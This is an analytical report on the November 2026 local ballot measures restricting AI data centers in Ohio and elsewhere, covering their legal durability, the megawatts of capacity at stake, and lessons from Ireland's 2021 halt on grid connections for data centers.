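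Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC on November 6 that the company would press ahead with its data center expansion in the United States. She said the question after the election was how to "keep investing to meet customer demand," and that OpenAI would keep building relationships with communities to get the computing power it needs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). She was unlikely to say otherwise that week, because she has to reassure investors as well as towns.

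### How analysts judged the results

Gioino argued in Fortune that voters had raised the cost of building data centers but had not stopped it. She compared what OpenAI wanted to the "social license" that mining companies seek, meaning the continuing consent of people who live near a project. Zoning boards cannot grant this consent, and a company that loses it can expect lawsuits, slow permits and reluctant officials.

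This describes the results in Perry and Grove City well, because they left developers of large projects a way to go ahead. It fits most of the other results less well. Of the 31 binding results for the restrictive side, 17 were full or partial bans. A company cannot get around a 25 MW limit by paying more for electricity or buying school lunches, unless its offer persuades voters to repeal the limit.

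If towns wanted only better financial terms, the companies could easily afford them. OpenAI could double its $80 million commitment in Effingham County and still spend less than 1% of the project's cost. Power plants and lines cost much more, but the companies had agreed in principle to pay for them in full before the November votes.

Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers account for about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States, according to Stanciuc. The figure includes all planned capacity in those states, even projects that a new law might exempt or allow on stricter terms, so it doesn't measure how much capacity is at risk.

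The estimate shows why investors might care more about a governor's race than about a local ban. The Texas sites under construction include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 MW, and Nexus Hubbard, at 6,400 MW, which is meant mostly for Anthropic. Nexus Hubbard is more than 20 times the size of the data center that Hubbard, Ohio, rejected.

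## Will the restrictions hold, and will they slow construction?

Courts will probably uphold most of the new limits for future data centers, but developers who already had permits have a good chance of keeping them. The November votes stopped or threatened roughly 2,600 MW of data centers, less than a third of what two Texas sites now under construction would draw. The effect would be much larger only if many more places, or whole states, adopted similar limits.

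### Which questions voters may decide

Opponents of a ballot measure can argue that it should never have gone to voters. Trenton's officials made this argument against a petition for a 25 MW limit, but the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the petition needed only 128 signatures, not the 820 the city had demanded. Residents had submitted 336, according to Court News Ohio. This was the court's second data center case in a month, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The ruling makes it harder to challenge the other Ohio charter amendments over their signatures.

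Developers won a similar dispute in Frederick County, Maryland, where officials had accepted more than 21,000 signatures against a rezoning. A state judge ruled that the county's charter allows referendums on laws and that the rezoning ordinance is not a law in that sense, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. That would explain why the county did not vote on the rezoning in November.

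In Port Washington, Wisconsin, business groups sued over the measure on tax districts before the April vote, but the vote went ahead. The measure may be invalid because state law already sets out how a city creates such a district, and residents cannot use an initiative to change a procedure that state law prescribes. But in 2003 the state's supreme court let residents of Mount Horeb propose a rule requiring a vote before the village started any building project costing $1 million or more. Port Washington's rule is similar, although the state's procedure for tax districts is more detailed.

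Grove City's voter-approval rule has an even closer precedent. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a charter provision in Eastlake, another Ohio city, that required voters to approve any change in land use.

### Preemption and the bills in play

Cities and townships get most of their powers from the state, so a legislature can usually override a local ban by passing a law (preemption). A city council can't repeal a limit in the city charter on its own, but the state can still override it. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves, but a statewide law still overrides a local zoning rule that conflicts with it.

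Politics make it unlikely that states will override the local restrictions for now. Several states have overridden local limits on housing, but *Federalism will save the data centers* (Reason, 2026) argued that data centers are too unpopular for states to do the same for them. State lawmakers have also become less interested in attracting data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 data center bills for the 2026 sessions, of which only about 11% created or increased incentives, compared with 32% of an earlier set of 308 bills.

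| Bill | Main effect on local limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota SB 135 | Stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers | Passed |
| New Hampshire construction bill | Would have restricted towns' oversight, after amendment | Failed |
| Maine LD 307 | Would have paused construction statewide until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Local Control Protection Act (US House) | Would protect local governments that refuse data centers from developers' lawsuits | Introduced June 11 |
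| Data Center Community Empowerment Act (US House and Senate) | Would strengthen communities' position, according to its sponsors | Introduced in the House November 18 |
| House Resolution 1471 | Calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes | Introduced; would not be binding |

MultiState described the South Dakota law as a compromise, which lawmakers passed after considering a statewide moratorium. A later legislature could repeal it.

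The federal proposals would mostly help towns. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored the Local Control Protection Act, which would also require developers to sign community benefit agreements before they could get federal tax incentives, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). Members of both parties introduced the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, as Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) announced. The buffer comes from a "Data Center Bill of Rights" by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, described in TechRadar's *A step too far?*

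The House has also passed, by a wide margin, a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover their electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The bill would not affect zoning. Any of these federal bills that does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

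Congress could also restrict local governments' authority over data centers. In 1996 it barred them from using zoning to shut out cell phone service but left them most decisions about individual towers. A similar law for data centers would override a full ban and perhaps a 25 MW limit, but it would need votes from lawmakers whose constituents mostly oppose data centers.

### Claims for compensation and unfair treatment

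The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and a regulation can sometimes count as a taking. A landowner has a strong claim if a rule leaves the land with no economic use, but farmland that cannot become a data center can still be farmed. In other cases, courts weigh the loss against the public purpose and the owner's reasonable expectations, and the government usually wins. In 1926 the US Supreme Court upheld zoning in Euclid, Ohio, although the landowner said it had cut the land's value from $10,000 an acre to $2,500.

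The developer K-Nova is challenging an Ohio village's moratorium on land that the company says it may use only for a data center, according to Scioto Post. If the company is right, it may have a better argument than most, because the moratorium leaves the land with no permitted use, at least for a time. The village could weaken the claim by allowing other uses. Even a successful takings claim usually brings the owner money rather than a building permit.

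The largest known claim for damages is in Monroe Township, New Jersey, where the developer Hexa Builders wants $300 million for the lost value of its project. Hexa argues that the township's ban violates the company's right to equal protection by treating data centers worse than warehouses and other buildings with similar effects. It also says the ban violates free speech, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The township moved the case to federal court and in late July asked the court to dismiss it.

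The equal protection claim looks weak, because a local government needs only a rational reason to treat two kinds of business differently. Data centers use far more electricity than warehouses, and that difference would probably be reason enough. The free speech claim is more unusual and even harder to reconcile with ordinary zoning, which often bans particular businesses from parts of a town.

Developers have brought similar cases elsewhere. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits in which developers argue that new moratoriums expressly target particular companies. Other developers say officials exceeded their authority, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Such claims could be more likely to succeed where a council skipped a required hearing or changed its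 rules just after receiving an application.

The cost of fighting even a weak lawsuit can frighten officials in a small town. Bresnahan argued that local leaders often must either approve a project residents oppose or drain the budget on a case they may not be able to sustain. So far, the threat of legal costs has not stopped bans from spreading near Monroe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that Cherry Hill, Millville, Medford and Collingswood were considering or passing their own.

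### Projects that already had approval

Vested rights protect a project from rules that a government adopts after approving it. In many states, the developer must have a valid permit and have spent a substantial amount because of it. Protection starts earlier in Ohio, where the state supreme court has long held that a developer who files a proper permit application is generally entitled to a decision under the zoning in force that day. K-Nova also relies on this rule, saying it applied weeks before anyone proposed the moratorium.

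Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new data center rules in October, but its planning commission approved a project 5 to 0 on November 12, without a lawsuit, because the developers had applied earlier. The developers said they would still try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

In Urbana, Ohio, the dispute began before the November ban. The council unanimously reversed zoning changes that had allowed data centers on about 230 acres and adopted a 12-month moratorium. Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* reports that days later Thor Equities, the developer in the Augusta Township dispute, sued in federal court to save its project. The company wants to build 460,000 square feet there, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving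 way for big data centers* (2026). If Thor wins because it had already acquired rights under the old zoning, the voters' ban may not apply to it either.

Meta's position in Piqua is less certain. It had development and utility agreements with the city before the vote, but these are not building permits. They might give Meta a claim for breach of contract even if the new rule blocks the data center. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists Piqua as one of the eight, and Bonatesta also counts eight partial bans in Ohio. Piqua's measure is therefore more likely a size limit than the full ban some reporters described, and Urbana's is probably the third full ban.

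### Trenton

Trenton will probably be the first major test of how a voter-approved limit applies to a data center already under construction. The real estate developer Prologis is preparing 140 acres there for a data center of nearly a million square feet that Amazon Web Services will use, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). The city agreed to sell the land in spring 2024, but most residents did not find out until the sale closed in fall 2025.

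According to Giella, Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the industrial district, began approving the plans that September and issued a zoning certificate on December 16. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval on April 29, 2026. The city kept issuing permits during the appeal, which failed in June. Residents filed their petition for a charter amendment in July.

On November 9, after the measure passed, attorneys for residents demanded that the city revoke the certificate. Prologis sued three days later, saying it had spent more than $42 million and arguing that Trenton could not lawfully apply the amendment to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project." The residents' attorneys dispute Prologis's reading of the law, according to Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*.

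"Substantially constructed" seems like an overstatement. At the $10 million per megawatt estimated for Janesville, a 250 MW data center would cost $2.5 billion, and $42 million is less than 2% of that. But how much has been built may not matter much, since Ohio's rule depends mainly on when the developer applied, and Prologis had its zoning certificate seven months before the petition.

Residents have a better chance if they can show that the original approval was invalid. They could also argue that Prologis took a risk by continuing to spend after July, when it knew about the petition. That argument would help them under a rule based on spending, but less so under a rule based on the application date.

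*Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that construction was continuing in mid-November despite the vote. If Prologis wins the lawsuit, it can build all 250 MW. If it loses, it can build at most 25 MW, which may be too little to justify finishing a data center designed for 250 MW.

A settlement could also let the project go ahead, as one did for a data center in Saline Township, Michigan. Trenton says it will defend the lawsuit, but its officials approved the project and tried to keep the amendment off the ballot, so they have little reason to want it to succeed against Prologis. Residents may need to join the case to make sure someone argues their side fully.

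### Sunbury and Wilmington

Sunbury's 25 MW limit is more likely to stop a project, because Amazon's $2 billion data center was at an earlier stage. Trey Dockendorf, a resident who supported the measure, said the city had not approved a development agreement. According to Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026), City Manager Daryl Hennessy said the limit would take effect once the county certified the election results, and that lawyers were still working out how it would affect Amazon.

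Announcing a project does not create vested rights. If Amazon filed a proper permit application before the limit took effect, it can argue that the old rules apply, as Prologis does. Otherwise, it has to keep the data center within the limit, persuade voters to change the charter, or build elsewhere. At $10 million per megawatt, $2 billion would pay for about 200 MW, eight times the limit.

Wilmington voters rejected all four rezonings for Amazon's proposed $6 billion campus, but the city has kept working on the project. In late November, it was considering a 20-year agreement to reserve water and sewer capacity for the campus. Amazon would build the infrastructure and the city would then own it, according to *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* (Shakur, 2026).

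A resident has also sued over emergency legislation tied to the rezoning, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. If courts let the council use emergency legislation to rezone the land, residents generally could not hold another referendum, and opponents will have won the vote without stopping the project. A charter amendment like Sunbury's is harder for a council to bypass.

### How many megawatts are at stake?

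The table estimates the capacity that the November votes stopped or put at risk. Where a developer has not given a power figure, the estimate uses either $10 million per megawatt or the 230 watts per square foot planned for Monterey Park.

| Project | Megawatts | Basis | Position after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard, Ohio | 300 | Reported | Dead, according to the mayor |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | 150 | Size of the planned power plant | Apparently abandoned |
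| Trenton, Ohio (Prologis) | 250 | Reported | Under construction and in court |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | 800 | Reported | Needs voters' approval |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 600 | Cost | Rezoning rejected, but city still negotiating |
| Sunbury, Ohio | 200 | Cost | City lawyers reviewing |
| Piqua, Ohio | 160 | Floor area | Effect of the vote unclear |
| Urbana, Ohio | 105 | Floor area | In court since June |
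| Total | 2,565 | | |

Only 450 MW of this comes from projects that seem to be over. The total leaves out three Ohio projects whose power demand is unclear. One of them, planned by Port Washington developer Vantage in the city of Oregon, has definitely stopped. The limit there passed with 60.7% of the vote, and the company said "this opportunity will not move forward as proposed," according to AIStockWire. The other two are Aligned Data Centers' project in Pataskala, which the council had already refused, and EdgeConneX's in Ashville.

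A high estimate is about 6,600 MW. It assumes 300 MW for each of the three missing projects and uses one report's figure of 1,400 MW for Piqua. It also assumes a cost of $5 million per megawatt instead of $10 million, which doubles the figures for Sunbury and Wilmington. It includes a separate 18-building Amazon campus just outside Trenton, which would draw about 1,125 MW if its buildings were like the four that Prologis is building. Most of the range from 450 to 6,600 MW depends on court rulings and a few uncertain project sizes.

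A national comparison is difficult because published totals for data centers under construction depend on what analysts count, but a few projects show the scale. The two large Texas sites, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, total 8,220 MW. Adding the campuses planned for Port Washington, Effingham County in Georgia and Box Elder County in Utah brings the total to about 23,900 MW. The main estimate is 11% of that total, and the high estimate is 28%. Companies have many other projects, so the national shares must be considerably smaller.

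John McWilliams of the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield said that US data center capacity under construction rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). If at least 5,300 MW was under construction in December, the six-month increase was as large as everything in the table combined. Nexus Hubbard alone is larger than 5,300 MW, though a company may build a site of that size in stages over many years.

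Some of the threatened projects would not have opened anyway. Developers often propose more sites than they need, and some projects fail to get power or customers. This is also true of projects in the national pipeline, so it affects both sides of the comparison.

### Will companies move or slow down?

Local restrictions may push construction elsewhere, because a company that loses a site still has customers and will try to serve them from another location. Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, told The Independent that a setback in one place would not necessarily eliminate the demand, according to EconoTimes. Amazon and Google have plans in many states. The trade group that complained about Monterey Park's ban also described a local loss, saying the vote signaled that the area was "closed for business," according to Governing.

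But moving a data center takes time. The developer needs new land and a new agreement with a utility, which may have to study the grid again and build new lines. Delay is expensive mainly because the building earns nothing in the meantime. If a customer paid $120 a month for each kilowatt of capacity, a 250 MW data center would earn $360 million a year, more than eight times what Prologis says it has spent in Trenton. Lenders may also charge more, or wait for all the permits, if they think voters could cancel a project.

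Lawsuits can delay data centers even where no ban exists. In Statesboro, Georgia, a suit seeking to overturn a rezoning has stopped the city from acting on a data center's special permit, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney*. Companies can reduce this risk by building in communities that want them, even if it may mean paying more for land or power.

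Developers could find it harder to move projects elsewhere if nearby communities copy the restrictions. Trenton's limit does not cover Amazon's 18-building campus outside the city, but on December 7, within five weeks of Trenton's vote, the trustees of neighboring St. Clair Township voted to ban data centers. The ban may stop a large Amazon development, according to Barrier (2026), in *St. Clair Township trustees vote to ban data centers*. Not all communities follow, however, and DeLancey reports that trustees in Sprigg Township refused to adopt a moratorium.

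The number of places with restrictions also overstates their effect. Many of the more than 125 Ohio communities with a moratorium probably had no project to block. Organizers in Granville called their measure largely symbolic for that reason, according to AIStockWire. In the main estimate, the 38 places that voted in November account for an average of about 68 MW each. Applying that average to every Ohio community with a moratorium would give a total of about 8,500 MW, which is probably too high.

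Over the next year or two, most of these projects are more likely to move elsewhere. The companies have other sites, and the capacity at stake is small compared with what they are already building. Delay could still matter to a developer, or to an AI company that needs computing power by a particular date. Displacement would become less likely if states adopted the same limits as the towns. Under Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment, for example, a developer who lost a site for a large data center in Sunbury could not build it elsewhere in the state.

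## What does Ireland's experience show?

Ireland stopped connecting most new data centers to its grid in 2021, but data centers' electricity use nearly doubled over the next four years because projects that already had contracts went ahead. The halt eventually slowed growth, and it pushed some construction abroad. Ireland's experience is better evidence of what a country can do when its grid runs short of power than of what a town's ban will do.

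### Why Ireland comes up in the American debate

Data centers use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in any other country that has reported its figures to the International Energy Agency, according to *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*, a December 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, told the AP that Ireland was a "microcosm of what many countries could be facing." Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, calls the country a "bellwether" in *Ireland's new grid rules signal shift in data center roles* (2026).

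In June 2026, Semafor's *Global backlash to data centers grows* linked Ireland's new power rules to American opposition and predicted that the issue would matter in the midterms. It dated Dublin's ban on construction to 2023, apparently referring to the 2021 halt on grid connections. After the election, Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, repeated a United Nations description of Ireland as a "cautionary tale" and suggested that the American results could influence Europe. She wrote that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll had called AI and data centers "crucial," but that figure also includes people who chose "major."

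The Irish writer Mullally (2026), in *That’s not a hum you’re hearing from your local data centre*, found the language of pro-data-center politicians in the United States strikingly familiar. In 2021 Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's deputy prime minister, had compared hosting data centers to having precious metals and gemstones in one's backyard.

### How the halt began

Technology companies came to Ireland for its tax incentives, English-speaking workers, EU membership and undersea cables. Data center capacity grew from 100 MW in 2010 to 1,543 MW in 2025, more than 99% of it in and around Dublin, according to KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a report for the Irish government.

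By 2021, companies had requested so many grid connections that EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, warned that Ireland might not have enough power plants to meet demand, IT Brief UK reported. That November, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told EirGrid and the company that runs the local lines to connect a data center only if doing so suited the needs of the whole system. They had to consider whether the site was in an area where the grid was congested, whether the developer could supply its own power, and whether it could use less when asked.

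Ireland's regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but its criteria were strict enough to act as one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. EirGrid halted new data centers near Dublin until 2028.

In 2022, South Dublin County Council, whose area includes one of the country's biggest data center clusters, adopted a development plan that barred new data centers, but the national government ordered it to remove the ban. The council could still refuse individual projects. In 2024 it turned down a Google data center because the local grid could not cope with the extra demand, according to AB magazine's *Data centres and the energy crunch*. Google appealed the refusal. Darragh Adelaide, an activist who lives near the cluster, had won a council seat shortly before the refusal after campaigning against data centers.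 He told the AP that Google's building would have employed only about 50 people.

### Electricity use during the halt

The figures below come from the CSO, Ireland's Central Statistics Office, which published the 2025 total in July 2026. A gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours.

| Year | Data centers' use (gigawatt-hours) | Share of metered electricity | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
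| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% | – |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% | 22% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | 10% |

Ireland's data centers now use more electricity than all of its urban homes, which used 18% of the country's electricity in 2025. Data centers also accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in the country's metered electricity use between 2021 and 2025.

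Data centers' electricity use kept rising because the halt covered only new connections. Companies could finish buildings that already had contracts and add servers to half-empty ones. Use could still grow. It averaged about 875 MW in 2025, little more than half of the installed capacity, and at the end of that year companies held contracts for another 300 MW not yet connected.

The slowdown since 2022 is probably due to the halt taking effect. Percentage growth tends to fall as an industry gets bigger, but the yearly increase in gigawatt-hours also fell, from 1,261 in 2022 to 690 in 2025.

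### Where the projects and the money went

Data center growth in Spain and the Nordic countries overtook Ireland's, according to an opinion column in The Irish Times (2025). Amazon repeatedly signaled that it might build new data centers elsewhere. The American company Digital Realty had a finished building in Dublin that sat idle because the company could not get a grid connection.

Irish builders followed the work abroad. Bloomberg's *Ireland Is Trying to Get Back on the Data Center Bandwagon* (2026) describes electricians and welders flying out of Dublin every few weeks to build data centers across Europe. KPMG estimated that Irish-owned companies earned about €2.1 billion from this kind of work in 2024. Some developers looked elsewhere in Ireland. Amazon, for example, planned a data center in County Offaly, an area of former peat bogs about an hour west of Dublin.

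Dublin had 1,150 MW of data centers in operation in early 2025 and was still Europe's second-largest cluster, just behind London, according to KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset*.

KPMG estimates that building and running data centers in Ireland supported 31,900 jobs in 2020 and about 19,500 in 2024, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. KPMG attributes the drop to the end of a major building cycle, and the peak came a year before the regulator acted, so the halt doesn't explain the whole drop. But the halt probably kept another cycle from starting.

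Other developers stayed in Dublin without connecting to the grid. In March 2026, Pure Data Centres Group opened a 110 MW private power system there, which it called Europe's first for an off-grid data center. Its equipment supplier said five more were under construction in the city, according to The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* (2026). The system can run on biomethane, a gas made from organic waste, but that can cost more than natural gas. Limiting grid connections can move fuel burning from power stations to data centers. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency has raised concerns about nitrogen oxide from on-site generators near Dublin.

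### Gas, emissions and household bills

Natural gas still produced 42% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. KPMG estimated that data centers account for about 4% of national carbon emissions, and acknowledged that new ones would add to emissions until Ireland has low-carbon backup for times when wind and solar power fall short.

People disagree about whether data centers help or hinder the shift to renewable power. Kevin O'Donovan of the wind company Statkraft, which is building nine turbines backed by a contract with Microsoft, told the AP that data centers speed it up by providing a buyer. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* says that data centers have used up almost all the renewable capacity added in recent years. These claims could both be true, since data centers may have led Ireland to build more wind farms but left little of the extra power for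 anyone else.

The ecological economist Seán Fearon made the main estimate of the effect on bills, which the same group published. In Ireland's wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed at a given time sets the price, and that is often a gas plant. Data centers run day and night, so gas plants set the price more often. Fearon estimated that this cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year. By his estimate, it added 8.5% to bills in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices.

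The mechanism is sound, but the estimate calls for some caution. Friends of the Earth Ireland, which commissioned the estimate with another campaign group, wants a moratorium. Fearon modeled wholesale prices, so his figure presumably leaves out any saving from spreading the cost of the grid over more sales. He also compared Ireland with a hypothetical Ireland without data centers, which doesn't show how much money the 2021 halt saved.

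### The rules that replaced the halt

On December 12, 2025, the regulator published a new connection policy that applies only to data centers. Those that want more than 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) must provide on-site or nearby generation that they can turn on when needed, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). They must also supply that power to the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Within six years of a data center's opening, new renewable projects in Ireland must produce at least 80% as much electricity as the data center uses in a year.

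A data center that draws a steady 100 MW would need new renewables averaging 80 MW. Irish wind farms typically produce around 30% of their maximum over a year, so it would take about 270 MW of turbines to supply that. The rule counts a whole year's output, so the data center can still rely on gas on a calm night.

Patrick Liddy, who heads an Irish trade group for companies that adjust their electricity use to help the grid, supported requiring data centers to provide power. "We are genuinely running out of power," he said in Latitude Media's *What Ireland's grid says about the hyperscaler challenge*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft criticized the regulator's plan and warned that Ireland could deter foreign investment, according to The European Correspondent's *Power hungry*.

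It is too early to know whether the policy works. In March, EirGrid had yet to explain how it would apply the rules, and one data center executive thought local generation would be hard to arrange in Dublin. But companies seem interested. KPMG counted about 1,400 MW of projects in development beyond those with contracts.

### How Irish opinion divided

Data centers were not a top issue in Ireland's November 2024 general election. As late as September 2026, O'Toole (2026) asked in *Ireland can’t be a dumping ground for data centres* why they had become a defining question everywhere except Ireland.

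In June the government promoted KPMG's finding that data centers "underpin" 876,000 jobs, nearly a third of all employment. Mullally (2026), in *Over 870,000 jobs created by data centres*, ridiculed the study. She had a point, because the figure includes jobs in fields such as health care and retail that depend on data centers in Ireland, and a hospital would not close if its records were on a server in another country. KPMG's figures imply that only about 3,200 people worked directly in running data centers in 2024, or two per megawatt. KPMG also said that its report was not a cost-benefit analysis. Its warning that Ireland could lose up to 94,000 jobs if data centers are limited is more relevant, though that too depends on assumptions about what companies would do (Irish Examiner, *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*).

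In September, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called for a "radical rethink" by the governing parties. Boylan and Byrne (2026), an opposition politician and a government politician, then debated a moratorium in *Should we put a pause on data centre development?*, and thousands of people marched for one in Dublin in early November. Marches and newspaper columns don't measure how many people agree, and people in some places want the business. In Rhode, the Offaly village near Amazon's planned site, Gerard Whelan, a builder, told the AP that he expected to get work from it.

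### What carries over to the United States

The lesson from Ireland that applies best to US towns is that restrictions take time to affect electricity use. A town that bans data centers should expect those that already have approval or contracts to keep growing, as Prologis is trying to do in Trenton, Ohio. Even a successful ban may not reduce local electricity use for years.

Restrictions can displace data centers in the United States too, and moving should be easier there. A company that leaves Dublin for Spain has to deal with another country's grid and laws, but an American developer may only have to cross a town boundary. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved over the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. The institute wants a national pause for this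 reason. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, makes the same observation but concludes that pauses are pointless, since they add no power plants and the demand moves elsewhere. Ireland's record partly supports him because the halt itself added no supply, but it also gave the regulator time to write rules that require new supply.

South Dublin's failed ban is a warning that a higher level of government can override a local one, as American states can.

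Ireland's regulator limited grid connections to prevent blackouts, while American voters also objected to noise, lost farmland and secrecy. Limiting connections does not address those other objections. Some residents of Clondalkin, in west Dublin, say they hear a constant low hum from a data center there.

American towns also lack the Irish regulator's main tool, which is control over grid connections. Towns control land use, so they generally cannot make a developer build wind farms in exchange for a connection. A company that supplied all its own power might satisfy the Irish rules and still exceed Trenton's 25 MW limit. Lifting that limit would take another public vote, whereas Ireland's regulator needed only a public consultation to end its halt.

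Ireland also has a much smaller grid, with peak demand of about 6,000 MW, roughly 1% of the US total, according to Uptime Institute's *Ireland* (2026). The Nexus Hubbard site in Texas would draw more than that on its own. A few large data centers can therefore threaten Ireland's electricity supply, while stopping one in Ohio barely changes the balance of supply and demand on a grid that covers 13 states.

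Virginia and Texas resemble Ireland more closely than the towns that voted do. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that data centers used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, though the state can draw on its neighbors' power plants more easily than Ireland can. Texas has a largely separate grid, and its governor froze new data center connections in August 2026. Depp reports that companies there had proposed projects totaling 474,000 MW, more than five times the state's record demand, and that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Many of those projects will never be built, so Texas first has to find out which ones are real. It could then use Ireland's regulator as a model for what to require of them.
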